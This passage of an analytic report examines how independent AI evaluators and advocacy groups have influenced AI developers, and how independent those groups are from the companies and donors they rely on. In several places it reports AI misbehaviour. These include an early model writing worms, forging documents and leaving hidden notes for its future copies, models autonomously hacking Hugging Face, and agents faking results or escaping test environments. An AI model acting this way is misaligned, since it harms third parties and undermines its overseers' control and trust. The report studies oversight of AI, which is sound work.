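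Anthropic published first, but in its announcement it gave much of the credit to METR, then called ARC Evals. It thanked the group for originating the broader framework that had inspired its approach and for helping design tests of whether models could act on their own. Anthropic still chose the details and took the commercial risk of going first. It also had its own reasons to want such a policy, since its founders were worried about AI safety. METR therefore contributed substantially to this decision, but it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have written something similar a year later without it.

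OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both could see what Anthropic had done, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At another summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

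By February 8, 2025, two days before the Paris summit, METR's list of published frameworks included eight companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published theirs before the Seoul summit. The other five (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) had signed the Seoul commitments, and several published within days of the deadline. For those five, the promise to governments explains the timing much better than METR's proposal does.

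METR supplied an idea that governments could ask companies to adopt. Without it, the companies in Seoul might have promised something vaguer, such as "responsible development". METR has also kept the frameworks comparable by publishing surveys of what they have in common, most recently in December 2025. None of this made the frameworks binding, and a developer can still rewrite its own thresholds, as Anthropic did between its two risk reports in 2026.

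### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Evaluators rarely tell a developer outright not to release a model. Apollo Research did so in the spring of 2025, after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4 for its tendency to deceive. In some tests the model tried to write computer worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or internally.

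Anthropic printed Apollo's advice in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks that was published with the model in May 2025. It released a later version than the one Apollo had tested, but Apollo's warning may not have been the reason. Anthropic's own tests of the early version had found much the same behavior. The company attributed most of it to a known fault, the model's tendency to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, and said that further training had greatly reduced the problem. Developers also normally keep training a model after its early versions, so the one Apollo tested might never have been released to the public.

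Apollo did not formally test the final version, so it could not say whether the problem it had reported was gone. Anthropic based its claim of improvement on its own tests and on automated interviews with the model. Five months later, for its review of the pilot sabotage report, METR asked Anthropic about a similar issue, a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the company's models, and about what the company had done to remove it.

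The evidence for Apollo's influence is therefore weaker than the headline suggests. The evaluator did affect what the public knew, because Anthropic could have chosen not to publish Apollo's advice. The evidence would be clearer if a company had wanted to release a model but held it back after being advised against release.

### Anthropic lets evaluators in

Outside testers have also found weaknesses in companies' systems for monitoring their own agents, and the companies have fixed some of them. METR (2026) reported one such case at Anthropic. Testing there in early 2026 gave METR some practice at working inside a developer. METR wrote in March that it had helped develop methods for placing evaluators in AI companies and hoped to do more of this.

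In its May review, METR also disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication, and said it wanted companies to be able only to redact reports. Anthropic had not used its veto, but an evaluator that knows a company can block a report may write it more gently.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. Anthropic's announcement of October 15 put this into practice and removed the veto, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues' review appeared five days later under the old terms, because METR had agreed to do it before the announcement.

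Anthropic thus adopted what METR had asked for, within months, and Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. But at least three other things were pushing the company the same way:

- The hacking incidents of July and August had shown that its own checks missed things.
- Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. Companies that agree to slow down need some way to verify that their rivals are doing the same, and he presented embedded evaluators as the key step.
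- Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September, and it had pledged there to work with outside evaluators.

Amodei had made the original commitment earlier that month, so the Accord can't explain it. The incidents, which Anthropic had already disclosed by then, probably mattered more. METR's earlier work made the arrangement easier to agree on, because both sides had already tried a limited version of it.

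If METR did not exist, Anthropic might have given the job to another organization. Anthropic says it also works with SecureBio and Accenture, a large consulting firm, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. METR's distinctive contribution may therefore be what its evaluators look for and how much they publish, more than Anthropic's decision to give an outsider access.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This is a fair objection to the comparison with bank examiners, who have a legal right to be in the bank. A commitment that a company can cancel still has some force, since canceling it would attract attention, but Anthropic could cancel just when the evaluators found something serious.

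### After the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI gave outsiders access more briefly, after the most serious incident of the year. On July 11, 2026, an autonomous AI system attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems from start to finish without human help.

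On July 28, METR proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst such incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results.

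About a month later, OpenAI had allowed part of this. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient. The three investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, although the agents' misbehavior had started earlier. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using it.

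Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators published their analysis in the same week of August as OpenAI's technical report. The public therefore had two accounts of the incident, one of them from people who did not work for OpenAI. But OpenAI's own inquiry was already under way, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the company afterward announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. An attack on another company would have forced some of those changes even without the outside investigators. Unless OpenAI says which changes the investigators prompted, their influence can't be separated from that of the attack itself.

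### Contracts, codes and pledges

Governments have relied on evaluators most directly when they lacked experts of their own. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce brought in ARC Evals and other outside groups in 2023, when it had almost no AI researchers. The contracts are strong evidence that the government used outside evaluators, and they may also have let it start testing models several months sooner than it could have by hiring alone. That advantage faded as the Taskforce grew into the UK AI Security Institute, which now produces its own findings. In August 2026, for example, the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

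The EU has gone furthest toward making outside evaluation routine. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none. The second exception could matter a good deal, because METR had about 30 employees in 2026 and several developers now release new models every few weeks.

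Evaluators benefit from the Code because it creates demand for their work. Their part in writing it is harder to establish. Independent academics led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. METR and Apollo Research had been showing since 2023 that outside testing of unreleased models was possible, which made a requirement for it more realistic. Without drafts that tie the requirement to a particular group's advice, their work can only be called a plausible background influence.

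The White House Accord is a weaker document. President Trump published it on September 29, 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

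Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the Accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Those failures explain its timing better than anything evaluators did. Similarly, American regulators tightened the rules on antibody tests in 2020 only after unreliable tests had reached the market. Evaluators may have helped bring the idea of outside checks to the companies' attention, and Amodei had promoted it publicly that month. But the pledge lets companies work with "auditors" or evaluators, so a developer could satisfy it by hiring a consulting firm instead of working with METR.

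METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate the day after the Accord, too late to affect it. According to METR, the testimony covered the Hugging Face incident, patterns across the industry, and ways to anticipate future incidents. It gave senators an informed account from outside OpenAI, but it did not start their inquiry, because they were already pressing the company by then. midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Richard Blumenthal had written to OpenAI on September 9 and that Josh Hawley had given it until October 1 to answer 16 questions.

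METR had advised the American government before, with few visible results. Between June 2023 and March 2025 it answered at least five official requests for comment. One response, in October 2024, suggested improvements to a proposed rule that would have required developers to report on their models' safety tests. The rule rested on President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked three months later after winning the election, so the rule would have lost its basis however good METR's advice was.

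The Hugging Face incident has revived the question of who should investigate such incidents. Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to examine what happened. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR to help. Evaluators would then get their access from the government, and developers could no longer decide how long they stayed.

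## How independent are groups that rely on the companies and a few donors?

METR needs OpenAI's permission to investigate the company, while a federal investigator with legal powers would not. Outside groups depend on companies in other ways too. A group's donors may own shares in a company it assesses, and its staff may have friends and former colleagues there. A company may also own the group's work or have a right to cut parts of it. A group can have one kind of dependence without another. Epoch AI, for instance, needs nobody's permission to study a satellite image of a data center, but nearly all of its listed donations come from one funder.

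### Access on the companies' terms

METR wrote frankly about its dependence on access after its 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could leave silently until they had approved the use of their private information in the public report. These four stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether another company joined and left.

Companies that leave an assessment without public notice can bias the report even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose six companies join a pilot and two have serious security problems. One of those two expects a bad result and leaves. The public report then covers five companies, one of which has serious problems, so the rate appears to be 20% instead of 33%.

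The companies' option to leave can influence a report even if none of them uses it, because the evaluator wants them to stay. METR said that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

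METR might have worked harder to prove the claim if it had not needed the company's cooperation, though a careful scientist might drop such a claim anyway. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Companies can also give less access than they promised. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluation in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The assessors had no way to insist on more access than OpenAI offered. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

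### Where the money comes from

Epoch AI's finances are the easiest to trace. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since June 2022. Those with a stated amount total about $50.1 million, of which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $47.8 million, or 96%. All the other listed donors together gave about $2.2 million, while Coefficient Giving granted $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Coefficient Giving's share of total income is somewhat lower, because Epoch AI also earns money from clients.

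METR has a wider range of donors. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced METR's first large grant, about $17 million of a $38 million project shared with RAND. In August 2026, METR reported $71 million in commitments, more than four times as much. That is roughly $2 million for each of its about 35 people, so METR could probably lose a donor without closing. METR lists the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters. It doesn't list Coefficient Giving or RAND, but the list is incomplete.

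METR takes no cash from AI developers, and its *Why donate?* page rules out donations made by their employees or at their direction. METR seems to have been less strict at one time. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

The current rule does not cover people who invested in a developer, and several important donors invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and so did Eric Schmidt, whose nonprofit Schmidt Sciences supports both METR and Epoch AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led the round, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also supported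 both groups. This overlap gives donors an interest in how Anthropic does, although it has an innocent explanation. Few rich people worried about advanced AI in 2021, and those who did tended to fund both safety research and a company that promised to be careful.

Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims that the Anthropic shares held by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, grew in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion. Bass concludes that METR is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". The valuation is unverified, but if it is right, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation more than $77 million, which is more than METR raised in six months, so the foundation would have a motive to avoid bad news about the company.

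But this motive would affect METR only if the foundation supplied much of METR's money and METR's staff expected to lose grants for criticizing Anthropic. Epoch AI clearly depends on Coefficient Giving for much of its money, while METR does not appear to. A single case of a group losing a grant because it had criticized Anthropic would be stronger evidence than the size of anyone's shareholding.

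Advocacy groups are also short of donors. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that drafted AI safety legislation, closed in 2025 after failing to raise enough money. When only a few funders support a field, each can decide which groups survive without telling any of them what to say. Gyges describes Coefficient Giving as the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, but its overall share is unknown because nobody publishes complete accounts for the field.

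Developers also let METR use their models for free. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyze data during its 11 weeks there. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so some free use is no more suspicious than a laboratory accepting a test kit from the manufacturer. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which is closer to a subsidy. If the companies stopped providing them, METR would have to pay for tokens or do less work.

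### Friends, colleagues and spouses

METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It has also worked from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

Senior people have ties to one another too. Holden Karnofsky used to run Open Philanthropy, which funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was one of the first members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started METR, and Cotra came to METR from Open Philanthropy.

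Some ties between evaluators and developers are hard to avoid, because few people know how to test a frontier model and many of them learned at a developer. A former employee also knows where a company's problems are likely to be. But an evaluator may not want to embarrass a friend, or may hope for a better-paid job at the company. People who have worked together for years may also share assumptions and overlook the same risk. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. METR can assign someone else when an employee has a friend at the company, but that won't help with an assumption everyone shares.

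### Who owns the results

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20 OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the funding the same day, which surprised some of the mathematicians who had written the problems.

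OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI kept some back for its own tests and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the rest. Epoch AI's leaders explained that the contract had prevented them from disclosing the partnership earlier, and admitted that they should have negotiated harder.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That version was a different model, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, so the lower score does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. But people who saw the 25% in December needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. Epoch AI misled them by not disclosing this until that day.

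Epoch AI now promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements with companies. Before it accepts a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It still works for OpenAI, on projects that include an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. A group whose figures can influence how investors see AI would do better not to own these stocks.

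### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges also thinks Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank examiners is so misleading that it could undermine real regulation. Most of the facts behind this argument are accurate.

Gyges judges independence by the standard for accountants, who would usually have to step aside after dating or living with someone at the company under audit. That is about right. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle American regulators' charges that two of its partners had become too close to clients, one of them romantically. METR does worse than accountants on personal ties but better on pay, because accountants take fees from the companies they audit and METR refuses to.

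Gyges also reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving funded. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start but concedes this can't be proved. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up 14% of the total, a substantial share but not enough to control METR.

Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and doubts that more than a few of them are evaluators. That is an exaggeration, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff and six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Six people can investigate a specific question, as METR did with Anthropic's rate of progress, but they can't watch over a company with thousands of employees.

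Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Now that Anthropic has given up its veto, METR can publish an embarrassing conclusion, but it has no right to return to check whether Anthropic fixed the problem.

Gyges has a weaker case for blaming METR for not correcting the impression that it is like a regulator, because METR had already said in the statement *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. Gyges could fairly reply that METR should have repeated this when Anthropic's chief executive made the comparison.

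Anthropic has published criteria for evaluators, under which they should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criterion. It is less clear whether METR meets the operational one, because it relies on Anthropic for access and for some of the computing it uses in research.

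### When to believe a friendly evaluator

Ties to a company make an evaluator's reassurance less convincing, but they need not weaken its criticism. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous. An independent evaluator reports a problem with 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, with 10% of the safe ones. A friendly evaluator finds the same problems but gives the company the benefit of the doubt half the time, so it reports a problem with 40% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. A reader should then draw these conclusions:

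| What the evaluator reports | Chance the model is dangerous, if the evaluator is independent | Chance the model is dangerous, if the evaluator is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| A problem | 89% | 89% |
| No problem | 18% | 39% |

Criticism from the friendly evaluator is as informative as criticism from the other, but a clean report from the friendly one leaves about twice as much risk. The objections METR raised to Anthropic's risk reports in May and November 2026 are therefore credible despite its ties to the company. Readers have more reason to be cautious about METR's agreement, in both reviews, that the risk of catastrophe was low.

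The example assumes that the friendly evaluator is equally lenient about every problem. If it reported small faults but not large ones, its criticism would also mislead readers.

### Open evidence

Another way to deal with a friendly evaluator is to let outsiders check its work. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), giving her own view and not METR's, argues that this currently matters more than certifying companies' claims. She writes that an evaluator can verify only precise claims, and that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

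Cotra therefore wants evaluators to act more like scientists, who produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgment. She expects three benefits:

- Companies could learn from one another's safety practices. They have tried to share such evidence privately and found it very difficult.
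- Outside scientists, who gain much less than company employees from fast progress, could help set safety standards.
- Readers could tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts more weight on checking claims. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and publish the results. If Cotra is right about how vague those claims are, developers would first have to write more specific ones, which could itself be a benefit. "The risk is low" is hard to test, but an evaluator can test a claim that a model would be caught if it tried to disable its monitoring.

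Cotra thinks METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to her standard, although it left out the investigators' prompts and code. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, was much further from that standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

Even so, readers learned from it that Anthropic had been less sure of its position in private than in public. Brinsa adds that Anthropic privately thought its estimate of the speedup from AI was more likely too high than too low, which makes the public wording look less like an attempt to mislead. Readers can give this disclosure considerable weight because it was awkward for Anthropic, which had the right to remove it. To accept METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, however, they mostly have to trust METR's judgment, which Cotra hoped to avoid.

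More access can make this problem worse. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only one document. METR saw far more material for the November assessment, so Anthropic had more information to protect.

How much an evaluator can publish also depends on the subject. It can often publish the record of how an agent broke out of a test, because most of that record has little value to competitors. But evidence of how quickly a company's training methods are improving would be valuable to them. In such cases, a second evaluator could examine the same private evidence and say whether it reached the same conclusion. That would test METR's judgment without revealing Anthropic's methods.

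### What each remedy would fix

The most common proposals deal with different kinds of dependence:

| Remedy | Access | Money | Personal ties | Control of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Fixes it | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the law also protects publication |
| Licensing of evaluators | Helps only if developers must admit license holders | Helps if the license restricts funding | Helps if the license restricts ties | Helps if the license sets publication terms |
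| Pooled funding | No effect | Fixes most of it | No effect | Helps, because no single sponsor owns the work |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | No effect | Help by barring shares and some gifts | Help with known ties | No effect |

A legal right of access would be the most useful change for METR's work with developers. If a company could not refuse an evaluator, it could not quietly withdraw from a pilot, and the evaluator would have less reason to soften its report. Licensing would let a government exclude evaluators who are unqualified or too friendly with companies, but evaluators would then depend on the government for their licenses. Strict rules on personal ties could also disqualify many of the people who know how to do the work.

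Evaluators disagree about payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in more established industries. Fees would help with the staff shortage that Gyges describes, but an evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to please the developers who pay them. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with an independent body choosing the evaluators, but somebody would have to make the developers contribute. A pool of donations would be easier to set up, but it would not make evaluators much more independent if most of the donors owned shares in Anthropic.

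Conflict-of-interest rules are the cheapest remedy, and groups can adopt them without a new law. An evaluator could bar its staff from owning shares in developers and make them wait a year before taking a job at a company they had assessed. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. The review would cost very little compared with $71 million and would let readers judge specific ties instead of relying on general suspicions.

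Even a fully independent evaluator might be ignored. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations make sense only if laws require outside audits and require companies to act on worrying results, and that evaluations draw effort away from campaigning for such laws. The EU's Code of Practice has since partly addressed outside audits, but an evaluator's objection alone does not oblige a developer to act. It is harder to say whether evaluations crowd out campaigning, and both METR and Apollo Research have given testimony to the US Senate. If a law did force developers to act on evaluators' findings, independence would matter even more, because one bad report could delay a release for months and developers would have a much stronger reason to look for a friendly evaluator.

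## Do AI advocacy groups work as 1Day Sooner did, and have they moved companies?

Advocacy groups don't need a developer's permission to do their work, so they can criticize a company without losing access to it. But the company can ignore them. 1Day Sooner had a similar problem in 2020, when it asked governments to allow a kind of trial that many scientists considered too dangerous.

### What 1Day Sooner asked for

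Early in the pandemic, the researchers Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed using human challenge trials to test COVID-19 vaccines faster. Josh Morrison, who had founded a group for kidney donors, and Sophie Rose, a biology graduate, read about the idea and set up a website in March 2020 where people could volunteer. More than 38,500 had signed up by October. Morrison said in Complex Systems' *The future of pandemic preparedness, with Joshua Morrison* that the volunteers eventually came from 165 countries.

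Challenge trials can be much smaller than ordinary vaccine trials, in which researchers have to wait for people to catch the virus. If 1% of unvaccinated participants catch it over several months, an ordinary trial needs 2,500 unvaccinated people to see 25 infections. If researchers deliberately expose people to the virus and half of the unvaccinated ones become ill or test positive, they need only 50 unvaccinated people and have the result within weeks.

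In July 2020, 1Day Sooner organized an open letter to Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, asking the government to prepare for challenge trials immediately. The 125 signatories included 15 Nobel laureates. Collins, Anthony Fauci and two other scientists had already argued that results from healthy young volunteers might not apply to the elderly and wouldn't show whether a vaccine stopped people from passing on the virus. Other critics doubted that challenge trials would save much time, because the virus was spreading so widely that ordinary trials would also produce results quickly.

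1Day Sooner had unusual standing in this argument because it spoke for the people who would bear most of the risk. It also asked for permission to do one specific thing, and nobody who objected had to take part. Some ethicists worried that volunteers would be desperate for money or would misunderstand the danger. A survey the group sponsored found neither, though the group had an obvious interest in that result. It also pressed the organizers, on the volunteers' behalf, to publish their study plans before recruiting anyone.

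### What the British trial achieved

The British government announced in October 2020 that it would sponsor challenge trials. The first volunteers entered the study on March 6, 2021, and by July 8 it had enrolled 36 people aged 18 to 30, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. Researchers put a small dose of the virus into their noses and quarantined them for at least two weeks. Of the 34 people in the main results, 18 became infected. The infected volunteers had detectable virus by the second day on average, which surprised the researchers, and even those without symptoms shed a lot of it.

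The study did not test a vaccine. Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* recounts that regulators had approved the Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca vaccines by January 2021 based on ordinary trials. Challenge trials did not decide the approval of any of the first COVID-19 vaccines, so 1Day Sooner missed its original goal.

People disagree about why. Charles Weijer, a bioethicist who opposed the trials from the start, called them "a damp squib" and said preparing a suitable strain of virus takes too long in a pandemic. Alastair Fraser-Urquhart, a volunteer in the study who also worked for 1Day Sooner, blamed "ethical hand-wringing" for the delay. Morrison mentions scientific readiness as well as ethics and timing. Members of the committee that reviewed the ethics of the British studies wrote in The Conversation's *Human challenge studies* that the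 work had been worthwhile, but had helped more with understanding the infection than with vaccines and treatments.

It is also hard to say how much 1Day Sooner contributed to the British trial. In early 2020 the government's Vaccine Taskforce commissioned scientists to develop it, according to Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The group was at most a few months old then. A long list of willing volunteers may have made the decision easier, but the scientists and officials had their own reasons to run the trial. The trial's leader, Christopher Chiu, says its data on rapid tests shaped British policy on how often people should test. 1Day Sooner could claim some credit for that only if it made the trial more likely or made it happen earlier.

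1Day Sooner described its causal impact in a funding request. It also reviewed its failures there, partly because advocacy can take years to produce results. It intended to show the document to other donors too.

AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster challenge trials could have made vaccines available a few months earlier and saved hundreds of thousands or even millions of lives. A campaign with only a 1% chance of saving 500,000 lives would save 5,000 in expectation.

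### Two public statements in 2023

The first large AI campaign aimed at companies asked for much more. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

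No developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next frontier model. Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, the month the letter came out. Sam Altman gave no sign that the letter had changed OpenAI's plans, and he criticized it for lacking technical detail. He did say in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, which sounds like partial compliance.

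A developer that paused alone would have fallen behind the others, so even a sympathetic company had a reason to refuse. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, but the hacking incidents of that summer explain the timing much better than a letter from three and a half years earlier.

The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach. On May 30, 2023, it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The statement contained no request for their companies to act, so it was easy to sign, and there is no company decision to check for its effect.

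The statement's effect, if it had one, was on governments. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to it publicly and announced an AI safety summit about a week later. That summit led developers to publish safety policies, so the statement could have mattered if it helped bring the summit about. However, Sunak was plainly interested in the subject already. He had announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April and had met the heads of the same three companies a few days before the statement came out.

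### The Midas Project's list of promises

Other groups hold companies to their existing promises. The Midas Project, founded in 2024, records AI developers' commitments and reports when a developer fails to meet one. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

One of The Midas Project's cases concerned xAI, which published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. In May the group pointed out that the deadline had passed, and the press reported it. The group wanted xAI only to keep its promise. xAI published the final framework in August, about three months late.

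The Midas Project may have helped, but so did the EU. At the end of July, xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers to have such a framework, and this explains the August date at least as well as a complaint from May does. The group's records are still useful to journalists and officials, because a company is unlikely to announce that it has missed its own deadline.

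### Google's late safety report

PauseAI, a network of volunteers that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, ran a longer campaign over a broken promise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers had pledged to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. They had also agreed to explain how outsiders, such as governments, were involved in testing, "if at all". The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro went as follows, according to TIME and PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*:

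| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. |
| April 3 | A Google executive says there is no report yet because the release is "experimental". |
| April 9 | Google does not answer *Fortune*'s questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute tested the model. |
| April 16 | Google publishes a model card, a short document with a brief section on safety tests. |
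| April 28 | Google adds 17 pages on specific tests and mentions outside testers without naming them. |
| June 30 | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office. |
| August 29 | PauseAI publishes an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. Google names some of its testers. |

The safety documents came out two months before the protest, so PauseAI can't take credit for them. Journalists and policy experts were pressing Google by early April. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) quotes one of the experts, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, on the pledges Google had made to the Biden administration and the G7. Google had also said from the start that it would publish a model card after the experimental phase, so the journalists and experts may only have sped up its release.

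By the summer the remaining issue was who had tested the model, and when. PauseAI expected more than 100 people at its June protest, its largest so far. Its British members then emailed their members of Parliament and asked them to sign the letter, as *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* explains. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists the letter's three demands:

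- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever the company calls the release.
- Google should publish safety reports for all future models on a set timetable.
- For each release, Google should name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested the model, and say when they did it.

Google did not accept the demands and replied that it was already keeping its commitments. But it told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release, and that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had avoided the question about the institute in April. The letter and TIME's reporting together probably got the company to answer it, which is a small success for PauseAI.

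There is also some evidence that Google changed its practice. When it announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the institute early access and named the same three companies as outside assessors. This is close to what the letter had asked for, apart from the dates of the tests. But Google did not credit PauseAI, and two other pressures had grown in the meantime, since Google had signed the EU's Code of Practice and California had passed a law on safety reporting. Google met part of the demand, but there is no proof that PauseAI caused it to do so.

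PauseAI could have picked other targets. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and xAI had released Grok 4 in July but still had not published a report for it by late August. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was close by. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The choice suited a group whose main asset was members who could write to British politicians.

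Some people who worry about AI risk disliked the campaign's focus on public release. Like METR, they also worry about models that only a company's own staff are using, and even a report published on release day would come too late for those.

### OpenAI's restructuring

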